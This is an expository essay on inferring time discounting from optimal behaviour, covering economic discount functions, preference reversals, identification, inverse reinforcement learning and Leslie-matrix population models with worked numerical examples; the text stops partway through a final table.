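# Recovering time discounting from optimal behaviour in organisms and models

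## Discount functions and what it means to identify one

Time discounting means giving a gain less weight the later it arrives. Economists use it to describe how people save and borrow, biologists to describe when an organism should breed, and computer scientists to set the goals of programs that learn by trial and error. Most of this work assumes how fast the future loses weight and derives the best course of action. In the inverse problem, an observer watches an organism, a person or a program behave optimally and tries to infer, from that behaviour alone, how it discounts the future.

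Identifying a discount function from behaviour is hard because different discount weights can produce the same behaviour. Factors unrelated to the weights, such as a risk of dying or access to a savings account, can also produce it.

### Three discount functions

The standard framework comes from the economist Paul Samuelson, who in 1937 modelled choice over time as the maximisation of a weighted sum. Write c₀ for what a person consumes now, c₁ for consumption one period later, and u(c) for its utility, a number for how good that consumption is when it happens. The person then picks the plan with the largest value of

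D(0)u(c₀) + D(1)u(c₁) + D(2)u(c₂) + …

The discount function D gives the weight on a gain as a function of its delay, with D(0) = 1. *Measuring Time Preferences* (Cohen, Ericson and colleagues, 2019) defines the discount factor at delay t as D(t+1)/D(t), the fraction of the weight that remains after one more period of waiting, and the discount rate as minus the logarithm of that factor. Some authors instead write the factor as 1/(1+ρ) and call ρ the rate. A person who is indifferent between 100 now and 120 in a year has a rate of about 18% under the logarithmic definition and 20% under the other.

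Samuelson's own version had exponential weights, D(t) = δᵗ, so each period of delay reduces the weight by the same proportion. The main alternative in psychology is the hyperbolic function 1/(1+kt), and in behavioural economics it is the quasi-hyperbolic function, with weights 1, βδ, βδ² and so on. The parameter β lowers the weight on every future period by the same factor, regardless of the delay.

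| Delay in years | Exponential (δ = 0.9) | Hyperbolic (k = 0.2) | Quasi-hyperbolic (β = 0.7, δ = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.833 | 0.665 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 0.714 | 0.632 |
| 5 | 0.590 | 0.500 | 0.542 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.419 |
| 11 | 0.314 | 0.313 | 0.398 |
| 20 | 0.122 | 0.200 | 0.251 |

The columns differ most in how quickly the weights fall at different delays. The exponential weights fall by 10% in the first year and by 10% in the eleventh. The hyperbolic weights fall by 17% and then 6% over the same two years. The quasi-hyperbolic weights fall by a third and then 5%. At a delay of five years, all three weights are fairly close, so observing choices only at that delay would give little basis for telling the functions apart.

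### Time consistency and preference reversal

Suppose a person can have 100 now or 110 in a year, and assume for now that utility is proportional to money. With the exponential weights above, the 110 is worth 99 today, so the person takes the 100. If both payments are delayed by ten more years, the 100 is worth 34.9 and the 110 is worth 34.5, so the person still chooses the 100. With the hyperbolic weights, the 110 in a year is worth 91.7 today, so the person also takes the 100 now. But when both payments are delayed by ten years, the person prefers the 110, which is worth 34.4, to the 100, which is worth 33.3. After those ten years, the choice is between 100 now and 110 in a year, and the person who planned to wait takes the 100.

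That change of mind is a preference reversal. The date has changed, but the payments and the person's information have not. In this example, the hyperbolic chooser switches when the 100 is five years away, while the quasi-hyperbolic chooser switches only when the 100 is available immediately. A discount function that never produces such reversals is time-consistent.

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, proved that if the weight on a gain depends on its delay from the moment of choice, only exponential weights keep a plan optimal as time passes. In discrete time, a gain at date n+1 is worth D(n+1)/D(n) times as much today as the same gain at date n. When date n arrives, that ratio becomes D(1), because the choice is now between an immediate gain and one a period later. The original plan remains optimal only if the two ratios are equal for every n,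 which means D(n+1) = D(1) × D(n), and therefore D(n) = D(1)ⁿ. Not discounting at all is the special case D(1) = 1.

A genuine reversal counts against exponential weights, but a lack of reversals establishes exponential weights only for an observer who has already assumed that delay is all that matters. Weights may instead depend on the calendar date. Strotz's example is champagne on a birthday. A person may care about 26 September because it is three weeks away or because of the date itself. A weight attached to the date does not change as the date approaches, so weights on calendar dates can have any shape without causing a reversal. For instance, someone who weights each future year by the chance of living to see it has weights that fall faster in old age, yet always compares 2050 with 2051 in the same way. *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) extends Strotz's result to discount functions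 that change as the agent ages, and proves that nearly consistent functions lead to little regret over changed plans.

Actual preference reversals are also rarer in the data than the use of the term in the literature implies. In the usual experiment, people choose between 100 dollars now and 120 in a week, and at the same sitting between 100 dollars in a year and 120 in a year and a week. Many choose the 100 dollars in the first pair and the 120 in the second. As *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* points out, this is not yet a reversal, because people make both choices at the same time. The pattern violates stationarity, the condition that shifting both rewards by the same amount of time leaves the choice unchanged. To predict a reversal from it, the experimenter must also assume invariance, which means that the person would answer the "now or in a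 week" question the same way whenever it was asked. When experimenters have asked people again at a later date, a substantial number have violated invariance.

Better evidence comes from studies in which people face the same choice at two different times. In one that Cohen and colleagues describe, Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen let people choose a snack a week ahead and then, without warning, choose again when it was time to eat. The share choosing an unhealthy snack rose from 51% to 83%.

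### Three things called discounting

Impatience is an obvious explanation for why the person in the earlier example takes 100 now over 110 next year. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, use "time preference" only for this preference for having utility sooner, and "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later consequence. If the person is sure of the payment, spends it when it arrives and values money in proportion to its amount, the choice implies that the weight on next year is at most 100/110, or about 0.91.

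But the person may doubt the promise. Anyone who puts the chance of being paid below 10 in 11 should take the 100, however patient they are. The chance of dying before the payment has the same effect. A constant 10% risk per year of death or default multiplies the value of a reward by 0.9 for each year of waiting, which reproduces the exponential column of the table exactly, even if the person has no preference for earlier enjoyment.

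Or perhaps the person knows an investment that returns 12%. Then 100 now becomes 112 next year, and taking it is the right choice even for someone who wants to do all their spending next year. Frederick and colleagues conclude that choices between tradable rewards should in theory reveal nothing about time preference, since anyone who can borrow and lend freely takes whichever option is worth more at the market rate. But they also note that experimenters usually infer discount rates far above market rates, which is a reason to doubt that people choose this way. For example, a person with several thousand dollars in the bank at 4% has no financial reason to prefer 100 dollars today to 150 in a year.

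That objection weakens the investment explanation without establishing impatience, because doubt about payment could also explain the answers. Frederick and colleagues discuss an experiment by Uri Benzion, Amnon Rapoport and Joseph Yagil, who asked people to imagine arriving to collect their earnings from a "financially solid" institute that was temporarily short of funds. The respondents, who had lived through three-digit inflation, named the later sums that would make up for the wait, and their answers implied discount rates of 9% to 60% a year. Frederick and colleagues judged that doubt, inflation and interest could account for these rates entirely.

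Doubt about whether a payment will arrive can affect choices even when the experimenter promises certainty. Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma offered people 100 florins at once or 110 in a month, and 82% took the immediate money. When each option had only a 50% chance of paying out, 39% chose the immediate one. One natural reading is that people liked the immediate payment partly because it was safe.

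A discount function can also be understood in a weaker sense, as a way of describing behaviour. If a creature's choices are the ones that would maximise some weighted sum, the weights summarise those choices, whether or not anything in the creature corresponds to them. Samuelson himself called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise a sum of this form. This weaker sense is the natural one in biology, because a population's growth factor can serve as a discount rate even if no animal has preferences.

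The summary weight is enough to predict what the person will do when offered the same deal by the same payer. But if a bank guarantees the payment, an observer also has to know how much of the weight reflected doubt about being paid.

### Identification

In econometrics, a quantity is identified if unlimited data of a given kind, together with stated assumptions, leave only one possible value for it. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, stresses that identification logically precedes estimation. Asking 50,000 people instead of 50 reduces statistical error, but more data of the same kind cannot fix a failure of identification. A million answers to "100 now or 110 next year?" will not separate impatience from doubt that the later payment will arrive, because both explanations predict the same answers.

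Two explanations are observationally equivalent if they predict the same observations. The identified set contains every value that is observationally equivalent to the true one, and a parameter is identified in the strict sense if this set has only one member. The set often has many members but is still informative, because it excludes other values. Lewbel also insists that identification always depends on a model, even in a randomised experiment, because data can't exclude any value without some assumption about how they arose.

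Suppose that payment is certain, money is spent as soon as it is received, and utility is proportional to money. A single choice of 100 now over 110 in a year then implies that D(1) lies between 0 and 0.91, and this interval is the identified set. If the experimenter raises the later amount until the person is indifferent, say at 125, D(1) is identified as exactly 0.8. The discount function is still not identified, because an exponential with δ = 0.8, a hyperbola with k = 0.25 and any quasi-hyperbolic function with βδ = 0.8 all give D(1) = 0.8.

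A question about a two-year delay distinguishes the exponential chooser, who would want 156.25 to give up 100 now, from the hyperbolic one, who would want 150. An answer of 150 rules out the exponential function, but a quasi-hyperbolic function with β = 0.96 and δ = 0.833 fits the one-year and two-year answers as well as the hyperbola does. A three-year question distinguishes these two, because the hyperbolic chooser would want 175 and the quasi-hyperbolic one 180. Without a formula to connect the delays, each new question identifies the weight at only one more delay. If the person might doubt that the payment will come, each answer identifies only the product of the weight and the probability of payment.

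According to *Equivalent Representations of Non-Exponential Discounting Models*, a non-exponential discount function generally gives rise to two distinct preference models, one time-consistent and one time-inconsistent, that predict the same behaviour. The two models can support different conclusions about whether a person is making a mistake, such as saving too little. The paper also suggests that hyperbolic-looking discounting may be a simpler way for the brain to handle exponential discounting combined with the risk of death.

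### One optimum, many choices or a whole policy

Sometimes the observer has only one optimum, such as the age at which a species breeds or the path of one household's spending. This shows that the chosen plan was at least as good as nearby alternatives. If the plan could have varied smoothly, the optimum also determines the marginal rate of substitution at that point, which is how much later gain makes up for losing a little of an earlier one. Strotz warns against inferring the discount weight directly from this rate. For a gain given up now, the rate is the marginal utility of consumption now divided by the discounted marginal utility at the later date, so it also depends on how quickly marginal utility falls as consumption rises.

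An experimenter who can pose many choices can identify more about the discount function, provided the choices vary in the right way. Cheung (2024), in *Time Preference*, sets out what variation is needed for each purpose. If discounting is assumed to be exponential, one pair of dates is enough to find the rate. Detecting the declining rate of a hyperbola requires different gaps between the earlier and later rewards. Detecting the penalty β requires some choices where the earlier reward is immediate and some where it is not. To see an actual reversal, the experimenter has to repeat the question on the later date.

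The richest evidence is a whole policy, a rule that gives the agent's action in every state, including states it never reaches. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers goals from behaviour, often start from a policy. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, use an example to show what a policy can and cannot identify. A person can buy a gym membership, for a reward of −1, or go home. A member can then exercise, for a reward of −16 followed one step later by a reward of 30, or go home. With hyperbolic weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3 on successive steps, buying the membership and then exercising is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 at the outset, which is better than going home. Once the person has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so going home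 is better.

This person's behaviour depends on more than the discount function. Someone who does not foresee the change of heart buys the membership and never uses it. An observer who knows the rewards can then rule out exponential discounting, because an exponential discounter who was not going to exercise would have gone straight home and saved the fee. Strotz described two other responses, both of which require foreseeing the problem. The person may plan only what they will carry out, and go straight home. Or they may precommit, for example by arranging a penalty for skipping the gym, and then exercise just as a patient exponential discounter would. The observer can tell these two apart only by noticing that the person who precommitted was willing to pay for the penalty.

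An exponential discounter also goes straight home if δ is below about 0.59. Observing the whole policy rather than a single path narrows this range. An exponential discounter with δ between 0.53 and 0.59 would not buy a membership but would use a free one, whereas the hyperbolic planner would not use it. Knowing what the agent would do as a member therefore limits the exponential part of the identified set to values below 0.53. These values remain because an exponential discounter this impatient has the same policy in every state as the far-sighted hyperbolic one. If the observer must infer the rewards too, the policy also fits a person who does not discount the future but dislikes exercise by more than 30.

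## Leslie matrices and the discount rate that maximal population growth implies

An organism that divides its effort between breeding now and breeding later is trading off present against future offspring. An inherited pattern of breeding becomes common if the organisms that have it multiply faster than the rest. Using this principle, Robson, Szentes and Iantchev (2012), in *The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference*, reverse the usual order in economics by first finding the behaviour that natural selection would produce and then looking for preferences that would lead to it. In the simplest case, those preferences have a discount rate equal to the population's growth rate plus the mortality rate.

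That case rests on the strong assumptions that reproduction is asexual, offspring inherit their parent's pattern of breeding unchanged, and the population is so large that individual luck averages out. Survival and fertility at each age then determine everything else in the model. Shared risks, such as a harsh winter, do not average out, so they change the result.

### A small Leslie matrix

Suppose the females of a species live for at most three years and are counted once a year. One-year-olds do not breed. A two-year-old leaves on average 1.2 daughters who are alive at the next count, and a three-year-old leaves 2.4. Of the one-year-olds, 60% survive to the next count, as do 60% of the two-year-olds. A Leslie matrix contains these numbers, with a column for each age now and a row for each age next year.

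| | Per one-year-old now | Per two-year-old now | Per three-year-old now |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year-olds next year | 0 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Two-year-olds next year | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Three-year-olds next year | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

Each entry in the top row includes only daughters who survive to the next count, so it combines the number of births with newborn survival. *Constructing stage-structured matrix population models from life tables* (Fujiwara and Diaz-Lopez, 2017) calls this combined number fertility and the number of births alone fecundity.

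Suppose a population has 400 one-year-olds, 200 two-year-olds and 100 three-year-olds. A year later it has 1.2 × 200 + 2.4 × 100 = 480 one-year-olds, 0.6 × 400 = 240 two-year-olds and 0.6 × 200 = 120 three-year-olds. Every age group has grown by 20%, so the proportions are still 4:2:1, and the population will keep growing by 20% a year as long as the rates hold. A list of numbers that a matrix scales without changing its proportions is an eigenvector of that matrix, and the scaling factor is the eigenvalue. Here the eigenvector 4:2:1 is the stable age structure, and the eigenvalue 1.2 is the population growth factor λ.

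A population that starts with other proportions approaches 4:2:1 over time. The matrix's other two eigenvalues, complex numbers of size about 0.85, determine how quickly the departure from 4:2:1 dies away. Relative to the growing total, it shrinks by about 30% a year, because 0.85 divided by 1.2 is about 0.71. The eigenvalue 1.2 is called dominant because it is the largest of the three in size. The Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees that the population settles into steady growth by this factor each year if, for instance, females breed at two consecutive ages. If they bred only at age three, females born in different years would form three separate lines of descent, and the age structure could cycle for ever.

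### The Euler–Lotka equation and Fisher's loan

There is a more direct way to find λ, which Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, work through for three ages. Each of next year's one-year-olds has a mother who is now one, two or three years old. The mothers who are now two were one-year-olds last year, and those who are now three were one-year-olds the year before that. Next year's one-year-olds are therefore a weighted sum of the one-year-olds in earlier years. In steady growth each of those earlier groups is smaller than the next by the factor λ. Write F for fertility and P for the chance of surviving to the next age. Dividing through by the number of one-year-olds next year gives the Euler–Lotka equation:

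1 = F₁/λ + P₁F₂/λ² + P₁P₂F₃/λ³

The right-hand side falls as λ rises, so only one positive value of λ satisfies the equation. In the example, P₁F₂ is 0.72 and P₁P₂F₃ is 0.864. With λ = 1.2, the two terms are 0.72/1.44 and 0.864/1.728, or 0.5 each. The matrix gives the same λ. The equation also has a form in which age is continuous. Fujiwara and Diaz-Lopez compared the two forms on simulated life histories and found that grouping ages into whole years introduced very little error in λ.

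The equation looks like a sum of discounted gains, and the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher interpreted it that way. In *The Actuarial Treatment of Official Birth Records*, Fisher (1927) took up Thomas Malthus's comparison between population growth and compound interest. He showed that the population's growth rate is the interest rate at which the present value of a newborn boy's future sons equals one. In *Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (Fisher, 1930), a chapter of his book on the genetics of natural selection, he described a birth as the loan of a life and the births of that person's children as repayments.

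In the example, the loan is one female, and the expected repayments are 0.72 females after two years and 0.864 after three. At 20% interest, each repayment is worth 0.5 females today, so together they repay the loan exactly. Fisher named the rate the Malthusian parameter. Biologists now usually write it as r, the natural logarithm of λ. Here r is about 0.182 a year.

Fisher used Australian birth and death rates from about 1911 to calculate a rate of 1.23% a year for women. The rate is negative in a shrinking population, because λ is then below 1 and dividing by it gives later births more weight than earlier ones. Fisher supposed that negative rates were "unknown to commerce".

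### Reproductive value

The Leslie matrix has a second eigenvector for the same λ, which measures how much an individual of each age contributes to the population in the distant future. It gives each age a value such that a female's daughters in next year's population, plus herself a year older if she survives, are together worth λ times her own value now.

In the example, the values are 1 for a one-year-old, 2 for a two-year-old and 2 for a three-year-old. A one-year-old has a 0.6 chance of becoming a two-year-old, which is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. A two-year-old leaves 1.2 daughters worth 1 each and has a 0.6 chance of reaching age three, for a total of 1.2 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.4. A three-year-old leaves 2.4 daughters, also worth 1 each, for a total of 2.4. Each total is 1.2 times the corresponding value. Only the ratios between the values matter, so 5, 10 and 10 would work equally well.

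These numbers are the reproductive values of the three ages. A colony founded by 100 two-year-olds will eventually be twice as large as one founded by 100 one-year-olds, and it will stay twice as large because both will grow by 20% a year.

Fisher showed that the total reproductive value of a population grows at the steady rate even when its age structure is far from stable. A colony of 100 one-year-olds has 60 members a year later and 108 the year after that, while its reproductive value goes from 100 to 120 to 144. The fall in numbers in the first year is no guide to the colony's prospects, because all the survivors are about to breed. Fisher thought the reverse had happened in Great Britain. He believed that the population had begun to decline biologically at some point between 1911 and 1921, and that the census still showed an increase of some millions because people were accumulating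 at ages when they would have few or no more children.

Fisher's figures for Australia also show discounting. The reproductive value of women there peaked between the ages of 18 and 19. He wrote that it would have peaked at 16 without a positive rate of interest. A girl of 16 had slightly more children ahead of her on average, but they were further in the future.

Reproductive value can also be estimated directly, by counting descendants. Borger, Komdeur and colleagues (2023), in *The estimation of reproductive values from pedigrees*, tested this method on simulated populations whose true values they knew. The estimates were biased when they counted over a few generations and imprecise when they counted over many. The small matrix shows how the bias arises. After one year, 100 one-year-olds have become 60 animals and 100 three-year-olds have left 240, a ratio of one to four, whereas the true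 ratio of their reproductive values is one to two.

### Why the fastest-growing life history maximises discounted offspring

Suppose that inherited types differ in survival and fertility, and that natural selection leaves the type with the highest growth factor, λ*. That type also has the largest possible sum of expected offspring, discounted using λ*.

Robson and Robalino give a short proof of this. If another feasible life history has a smaller growth factor λ′, then by the Euler–Lotka equation its offspring discounted at λ′ sum to 1. Discounting the same offspring at the larger factor λ* makes every term smaller, so the sum falls below 1. It is therefore smaller than the sum for the fastest-growing life history, which is 1 at λ*.

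The converse also holds. For each value of λ, some life history has the largest discounted sum. Robson and colleagues show that this largest sum falls continuously from arbitrarily high values towards zero as λ rises, so it equals 1 at only one value of λ. No life history can produce faster growth than this λ, because at any higher λ even the largest sum is below the 1 that the Euler–Lotka equation requires.

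Robson and Robalino point out that this is circular as a method of calculation. Finding the best life history requires the discount weights, which depend on λ*, and λ* is the growth factor of the best life history. Economists modelling a household usually take the discount rate as given and solve for the plan, whereas here the discount rate and the life history are solved for together.

If the subjects already behave optimally, an observer can avoid the circularity by using the Euler–Lotka equation to calculate λ* from their observed survival and fertility rates, and then calculating the weights from λ*.

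### Reproductive value as a dynamic programme

Choosing a whole life history at once is complicated, but reproductive value breaks the problem into one choice per age. If v is the value of a female at a given age, measured in daughters at the next count, then

v(age) = F(age) + P(age) × v(age + 1)/λ

The first term is what she gains by breeding now. The second is the value of being alive next year, multiplied by her chance of surviving until then and divided by λ because the gain comes a year later. A three-year-old will not breed again after this season, so her value is the first term alone, 2.4. A two-year-old's value is 1.2 + 0.6 × 2.4/1.2 = 2.4, and a one-year-old's is 0 + 0.6 × 2.4/1.2 = 1.2. The ratios are 1:2:2, as before.

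This is a dynamic programme, a problem that can be solved backwards from the last period, with each choice taking into account the best that can follow. Robson and colleagues give each adult a budget of resources to divide between producing offspring and staying alive. For a given λ, the best division at each age maximises v at that age. The adult's choice needs to take the future into account only through the value of being a year older, which summarises everything that comes later.

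Suppose that two-year-olds could breed harder, raising 1.5 surviving daughters instead of 1.2, but that this reduced their chance of survival from 0.6 to 0.5. At λ = 1.2, breeding harder raises their value from 2.4 to 1.5 + 0.5 × 2.4/1.2 = 2.5, so it is the better choice. The population's growth factor λ then rises to about 1.221, which changes the weights. Breeding harder is still better at the new λ, which confirms that it is optimal.

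Borger and colleagues give a general test for such trade-offs. Extra breeding is worthwhile if the number of extra surviving offspring, divided by the loss in the chance of survival, is greater than the value of the next age relative to the value of an offspring. In the original matrix that relative value is 2, so a female whose chance of survival falls by 0.1 needs more than 0.2 extra daughters. The 0.3 extra daughters in the example are enough. Individuals with a valuable future should therefore be the least willing to risk it, which biologists call the asset protection principle.

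Because λ is not known in advance, one can start with a guess, solve the dynamic programme, calculate the growth factor of the resulting life history, and use that as the next guess. *Optimal life histories* (1992) extends the Perron–Frobenius theorem to organisms whose best action depends on their state, and it too combines dynamic programming with an iterative procedure.

### A two-age example

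Robson and colleagues illustrate the argument with a model that has only one choice. Every newborn survives to age one. From age one to age two the chance of survival is p, and nobody lives longer than that. Each individual has a fixed endowment of resources and uses a share x at age one and the rest at age two. A function u turns resources into offspring, with each additional unit adding less than the one before. The growth factor satisfies

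λ² = λu(x) + pu(1 − x)

which is the Euler–Lotka equation multiplied by λ², with an endowment of 1. At the best x, a small change in x has no effect on λ. Differentiating the equation and using this fact gives

u′(x) = (p/λ) × u′(1 − x)

where u′ is the number of extra offspring from a little more resource. Someone maximising u(x) + (p/λ)u(1 − x) would face the same condition. The organism therefore behaves as if it were maximising discounted offspring, with a discount factor of p/λ. Other criteria might recommend the same x, but this is the one that follows from growth.

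For example, suppose u is the square root function and p is 0.8. The ratio of the second share to the first is then (p/λ)². Substituting this into the growth equation gives λ⁴ − λ² − p² = 0, so λ ≈ 1.201. The best first-period share is about 0.693, and the discount factor, p/λ, is about 0.666.

| Share used at age one | Growth factor λ | Expected lifetime offspring | Offspring discounted at 1.201 |
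|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 1.185 | 1.273 | 0.980 |
| 0.610 | 1.198 | 1.281 | 0.996 |
| 0.693 | 1.201 | 1.276 | 1.000 |
| 0.800 | 1.194 | 1.252 | 0.992 |
| 0.900 | 1.166 | 1.202 | 0.965 |

The type with the most offspring over a lifetime uses 0.610 of its resources at age one, and it grows more slowly than the type that uses 0.693. The faster-growing type has slightly fewer offspring but has more of them early, so they can start breeding sooner. Its λ is only about 0.3% higher per period, but if the two types begin in equal numbers and nothing checks their growth, it outnumbers the other by about 17 to one after a thousand periods.

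At the optimum, a small increase in resources would produce offspring at a rate of 0.60 per unit at age one and 0.90 per unit at age two. An organism that did not discount would shift more resources to age two, until the difference between these rates reflected only its risk of dying before then. This organism does not, because it would need about 1.5 times as many offspring at age two, if it survived, to make up for the wait and the risk. This ratio, λ/p, is the marginal rate of substitution between offspring at the two ages.

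The example also shows that the circularity matters little in practice. With an initial guess of λ = 1, the best share is 0.610, which gives a growth factor of 1.198. Using 1.198 as the next guess gives a share of 0.692 and a growth factor of 1.201, which is already correct to three decimal places.

### Growth plus mortality

A discount factor of p/λ corresponds to a discount rate of

−ln(p/λ) = ln λ + (−ln p)

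The first term is the population's growth rate and the second is the mortality rate. In the two-age example they are 0.184 and 0.223 per period, which sum to a discount rate of 0.407.

The mortality term is the risk of dying before the gain arrives. The growth term would remain even if parents never died. With a growth factor of λ, an offspring born now becomes λ descendants by the next period, counting itself if it is still alive, so an offspring born in the next period is worth only 1/λ as much. *The stagnation paradox* distinguishes the same two reasons for breeding early: a parent may die before it can breed later, and offspring contribute more to future generations if they enter a growing population sooner.

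Robson and colleagues note that the growth term is the same at every age, while mortality may vary with age. The discount function is exponential when mortality is constant too. If mortality rises in old age, the weights fall faster at those ages. This causes no preference reversals because the weights are tied to age, much as Strotz's are tied to calendar dates.

The trade-off between offspring at different ages also does not depend on the number at each age. Robson and Robalino plot fertility at the three ages along three axes and find that all life histories with the same λ lie on a plane. An organism that gives up one offspring at one age always needs λ/P more at the next to keep λ the same, where P is the chance of surviving between the two ages. The trade-off between food at different ages does depend on the amounts if each extra unit of food adds fewer offspring than the last, as Strotz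 warned about consumption.

### Deaths that affect all ages equally

Robson and Samuelson (2008), in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, show that a more dangerous environment does not make organisms more impatient if the danger affects every age equally, although the formula suggests that it would. In their basic model everyone, including the newborn, has the same chance S of surviving to the next period. S then multiplies every entry in the Leslie matrix, and therefore λ as well, so it cancels out of the discount factor S/λ. The discount factor is thus the reciprocal of the growth factor that the population would have if nobody died before the last age, and the discount rate is the logarithm of that growth factor.

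In the two-age example newborns always survive, so p describes survival at one age only. Reproducing Robson and Samuelson's result requires survival to fall by the same proportion at both ages. The table compares this case with one where survival falls only at the later age.

| Survival from birth to age one | Survival from age one to two | Growth rate | Mortality rate after age one | Discount rate | Share used at age one |
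|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.184 | 0.223 | 0.407 | 0.693 |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | −0.104 | 0.511 | 0.407 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.124 | 0.511 | 0.635 | 0.781 |

In the second row the population shrinks by about 10% per period, yet the organism divides its resources exactly as before. Higher mortality makes later offspring less likely, but because the population is shrinking, each of them makes up a larger share of it. In the third row newborn survival is unchanged, so population growth slows too little to offset the extra risk, and the organism shifts resources towards early breeding.

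Birds suffer less predation than ground-dwelling mammals of similar size. They also invest more in maintaining their bodies, and heavily in rearing their young, which Robson and colleagues tentatively connect with a lower discount rate. But in the basic model, lower predation reduces the discount rate only if it improves survival after maturity more than it improves the survival of the young. Comparing adult death rates alone would not show whether it does.

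The same cancellation is central to a debate about ageing. Biologists often expect animals with many external causes of death, such as predators, to age faster. In *Extrinsic Mortality Can Shape Life-History Traits, Including Senescence*, Dańko, Burger and colleagues (2018) explain why the Euler–Lotka equation does not support this when the extra risk is the same at all ages. Adding a constant death rate τ at every age lowers the growth rate r by exactly τ, so r + τ stays the same, and so does selection on survival and fertility. But they argue that this result applies only to populations that grow freely, or in which crowding lowers survival equally at every age, and they regard both conditions as uncommon in nature.

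### Whose growth rate discounts offspring

Dańko and colleagues also warn that biologists use the letter r for two different growth rates. One is a type's own growth rate, calculated by applying the Euler–Lotka equation to that type's survival and fertility. The other is the growth rate of the population in which the type's offspring will compete, and this is the rate that discounts offspring in reproductive value.

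When a rare type's offspring are discounted at the population's growth rate, they add up to more than 1 if the type grows faster than the population and less than 1 if it grows more slowly. Discounting at the type's own growth rate would not distinguish these cases, because by the Euler–Lotka equation the sum is then exactly 1 for every type, whether it is spreading or dying out.

In the two-age model, suppose that nearly everyone splits resources equally between the two ages, so that the population grows by a factor of 1.185. A few mutants use 0.693 at age one. Discounted at 1.185, their expected offspring come to 1.019, and the mutants spread. Once they make up most of the population, its growth factor rises to 1.201. Discounted at this higher rate, an equal splitter's expected offspring fall to 0.980. The derivation of p/λ could use a single λ because a type that has taken over grows at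 the same rate as the population.

The distinction matters most when the population has stopped growing. All real populations eventually reach limits to their growth, and Dańko and colleagues point out that the growth factor is then 1, so there is no discounting for growth. A newborn's reproductive value is just its expected lifetime number of offspring under actual conditions.

The lifetime number of offspring and the growth rate can favour different types. *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* (Smith, Doulcier and colleagues, 2026) describes an organism that gives birth at a rate of 0.2 and dies at a rate of 0.1, so it has two offspring in an average lifetime and its lineage grows at a rate of 0.1. Doubling both rates would double the growth rate but leave the lifetime number at two. Smith and colleagues note that the faster type has the advantage while a population recovers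 from a disaster. The stage of life at which crowding limits the population determines which measure best predicts whether a new type can invade.

In the two-age model, crowding could stop population growth by lowering survival by the same proportion at every age. Survival from birth to age one would then fall to 0.832, and survival from age one to age two would fall from 0.8 to 0.666. The discount factor would still be 0.666 and the best first-period share would still be 0.693, but mortality would account for all the discounting.

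If crowding instead killed only newborns, growth would stop when their survival fell to 0.781, while survival from age one to age two would stay at 0.8. The discount factor would then be 0.8, and the winning type would use 0.610 at age one and have the most offspring over a lifetime.

These two populations have the same biology when uncrowded and the same growth rate of zero when crowded, yet their discount rates are 0.407 and 0.223. The formula p/λ gives the correct discount factor for both, as long as p and λ are measured in the same population under the same conditions. An observer who measured survival in uncrowded captivity and growth in the crowded wild would calculate a discount factor of 0.8/1 = 0.8 for both populations, which is wrong for the first.

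## Whether an optimal life history reveals a unique discount rate

An observer who can measure survival and population growth can calculate the discount factor as p/λ. But this formula assumes that natural selection maximises growth, so the observer can't use it to test that theory. A test needs a second estimate of the discount factor, based only on the organism's choices.

### One choice fits many discount factors

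In the two-age example, an organism with square-root fertility and a discount factor of 0.666 used 0.693 of its resources at age one. An observer who doesn't know the fertility function might see this share and assume only that resources x produce xᵃ offspring at both ages, for some a between 0 and 1. Each extra unit of resources then adds fewer offspring than the last, and this decline is slight when a is close to 1 and steep when a is small.

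The best share still satisfies u′(x) = δu′(1 − x), where δ is the discount factor. With fertility xᵃ, this condition becomes

δ = ((1 − x)/x)¹⁻ᵃ = 0.4434¹⁻ᵃ

where 0.4434 is the amount used at age two divided by the amount used at age one. Every value of a gives a different discount factor for the same behaviour.

| Fertility function | Discount factor | Discount rate per period |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of x (the limit as a approaches 0) | 0.443 | 0.813 |
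| x to the power 0.25 | 0.543 | 0.610 |
| x to the power 0.5 | 0.666 | 0.407 |
| x to the power 0.75 | 0.816 | 0.203 |
| x to the power 0.9 | 0.922 | 0.081 |

The discount rate inferred from the same split of resources between ages varies tenfold, depending on how fertility responds to resources. If fertility is nearly proportional to resources, the organism loses little by concentrating them at one age, so a slight advantage to early offspring is enough to produce a lopsided split. If returns diminish quickly, only heavy discounting can explain the same split.

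Natural selection could have produced any of these organisms. If survival from age one to age two is 0.8 and fertility is 0.837x^0.9, the fastest-growing type uses a share of 0.693 at age one, and its population shrinks by 13% per period. If fertility is instead 1.118x^0.25, the fastest-growing type uses the same share, but its population grows by 47% per period. We could distinguish these populations with a census, but not from the share alone.

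### Why costs help and endowments do not

Observing individuals with different amounts of food gives at most a lower limit on δ. With fertility xᵃ, an organism with twice the endowment uses twice as much at each age, so the share is 0.693 at every endowment, whatever the value of a. If the share stays the same down to the smallest endowments, δ must be above 0.4434, because a lower value would require negative fertility when resources are scarce.

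A change in the cost of later reproduction is more informative. Suppose that some of the food an organism stores will spoil, so that it must set aside α units now to have one unit at age two. Write r for the amount spent on early reproduction, s for the amount spent on later reproduction and i for the endowment, so that r + αs = i. The organism maximises rᵃ + δsᵃ, which gives

ln(s/r) = (ln δ − ln α)/(1 − a)

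If the observer plots ln(s/r) against ln α, the points fall on a straight line with slope −1/(1 − a). The slope gives a, and the height of the line at α = 1, which is ln δ/(1 − a), then gives δ. The organisms in the next table behave identically when α = 1 and differently at any other value of α.

| Cost α | s/r, logarithmic (δ = 0.443) | s/r, a = 0.5 (δ = 0.666) | s/r, a = 0.9 (δ = 0.922) |
|---|---|---|---|
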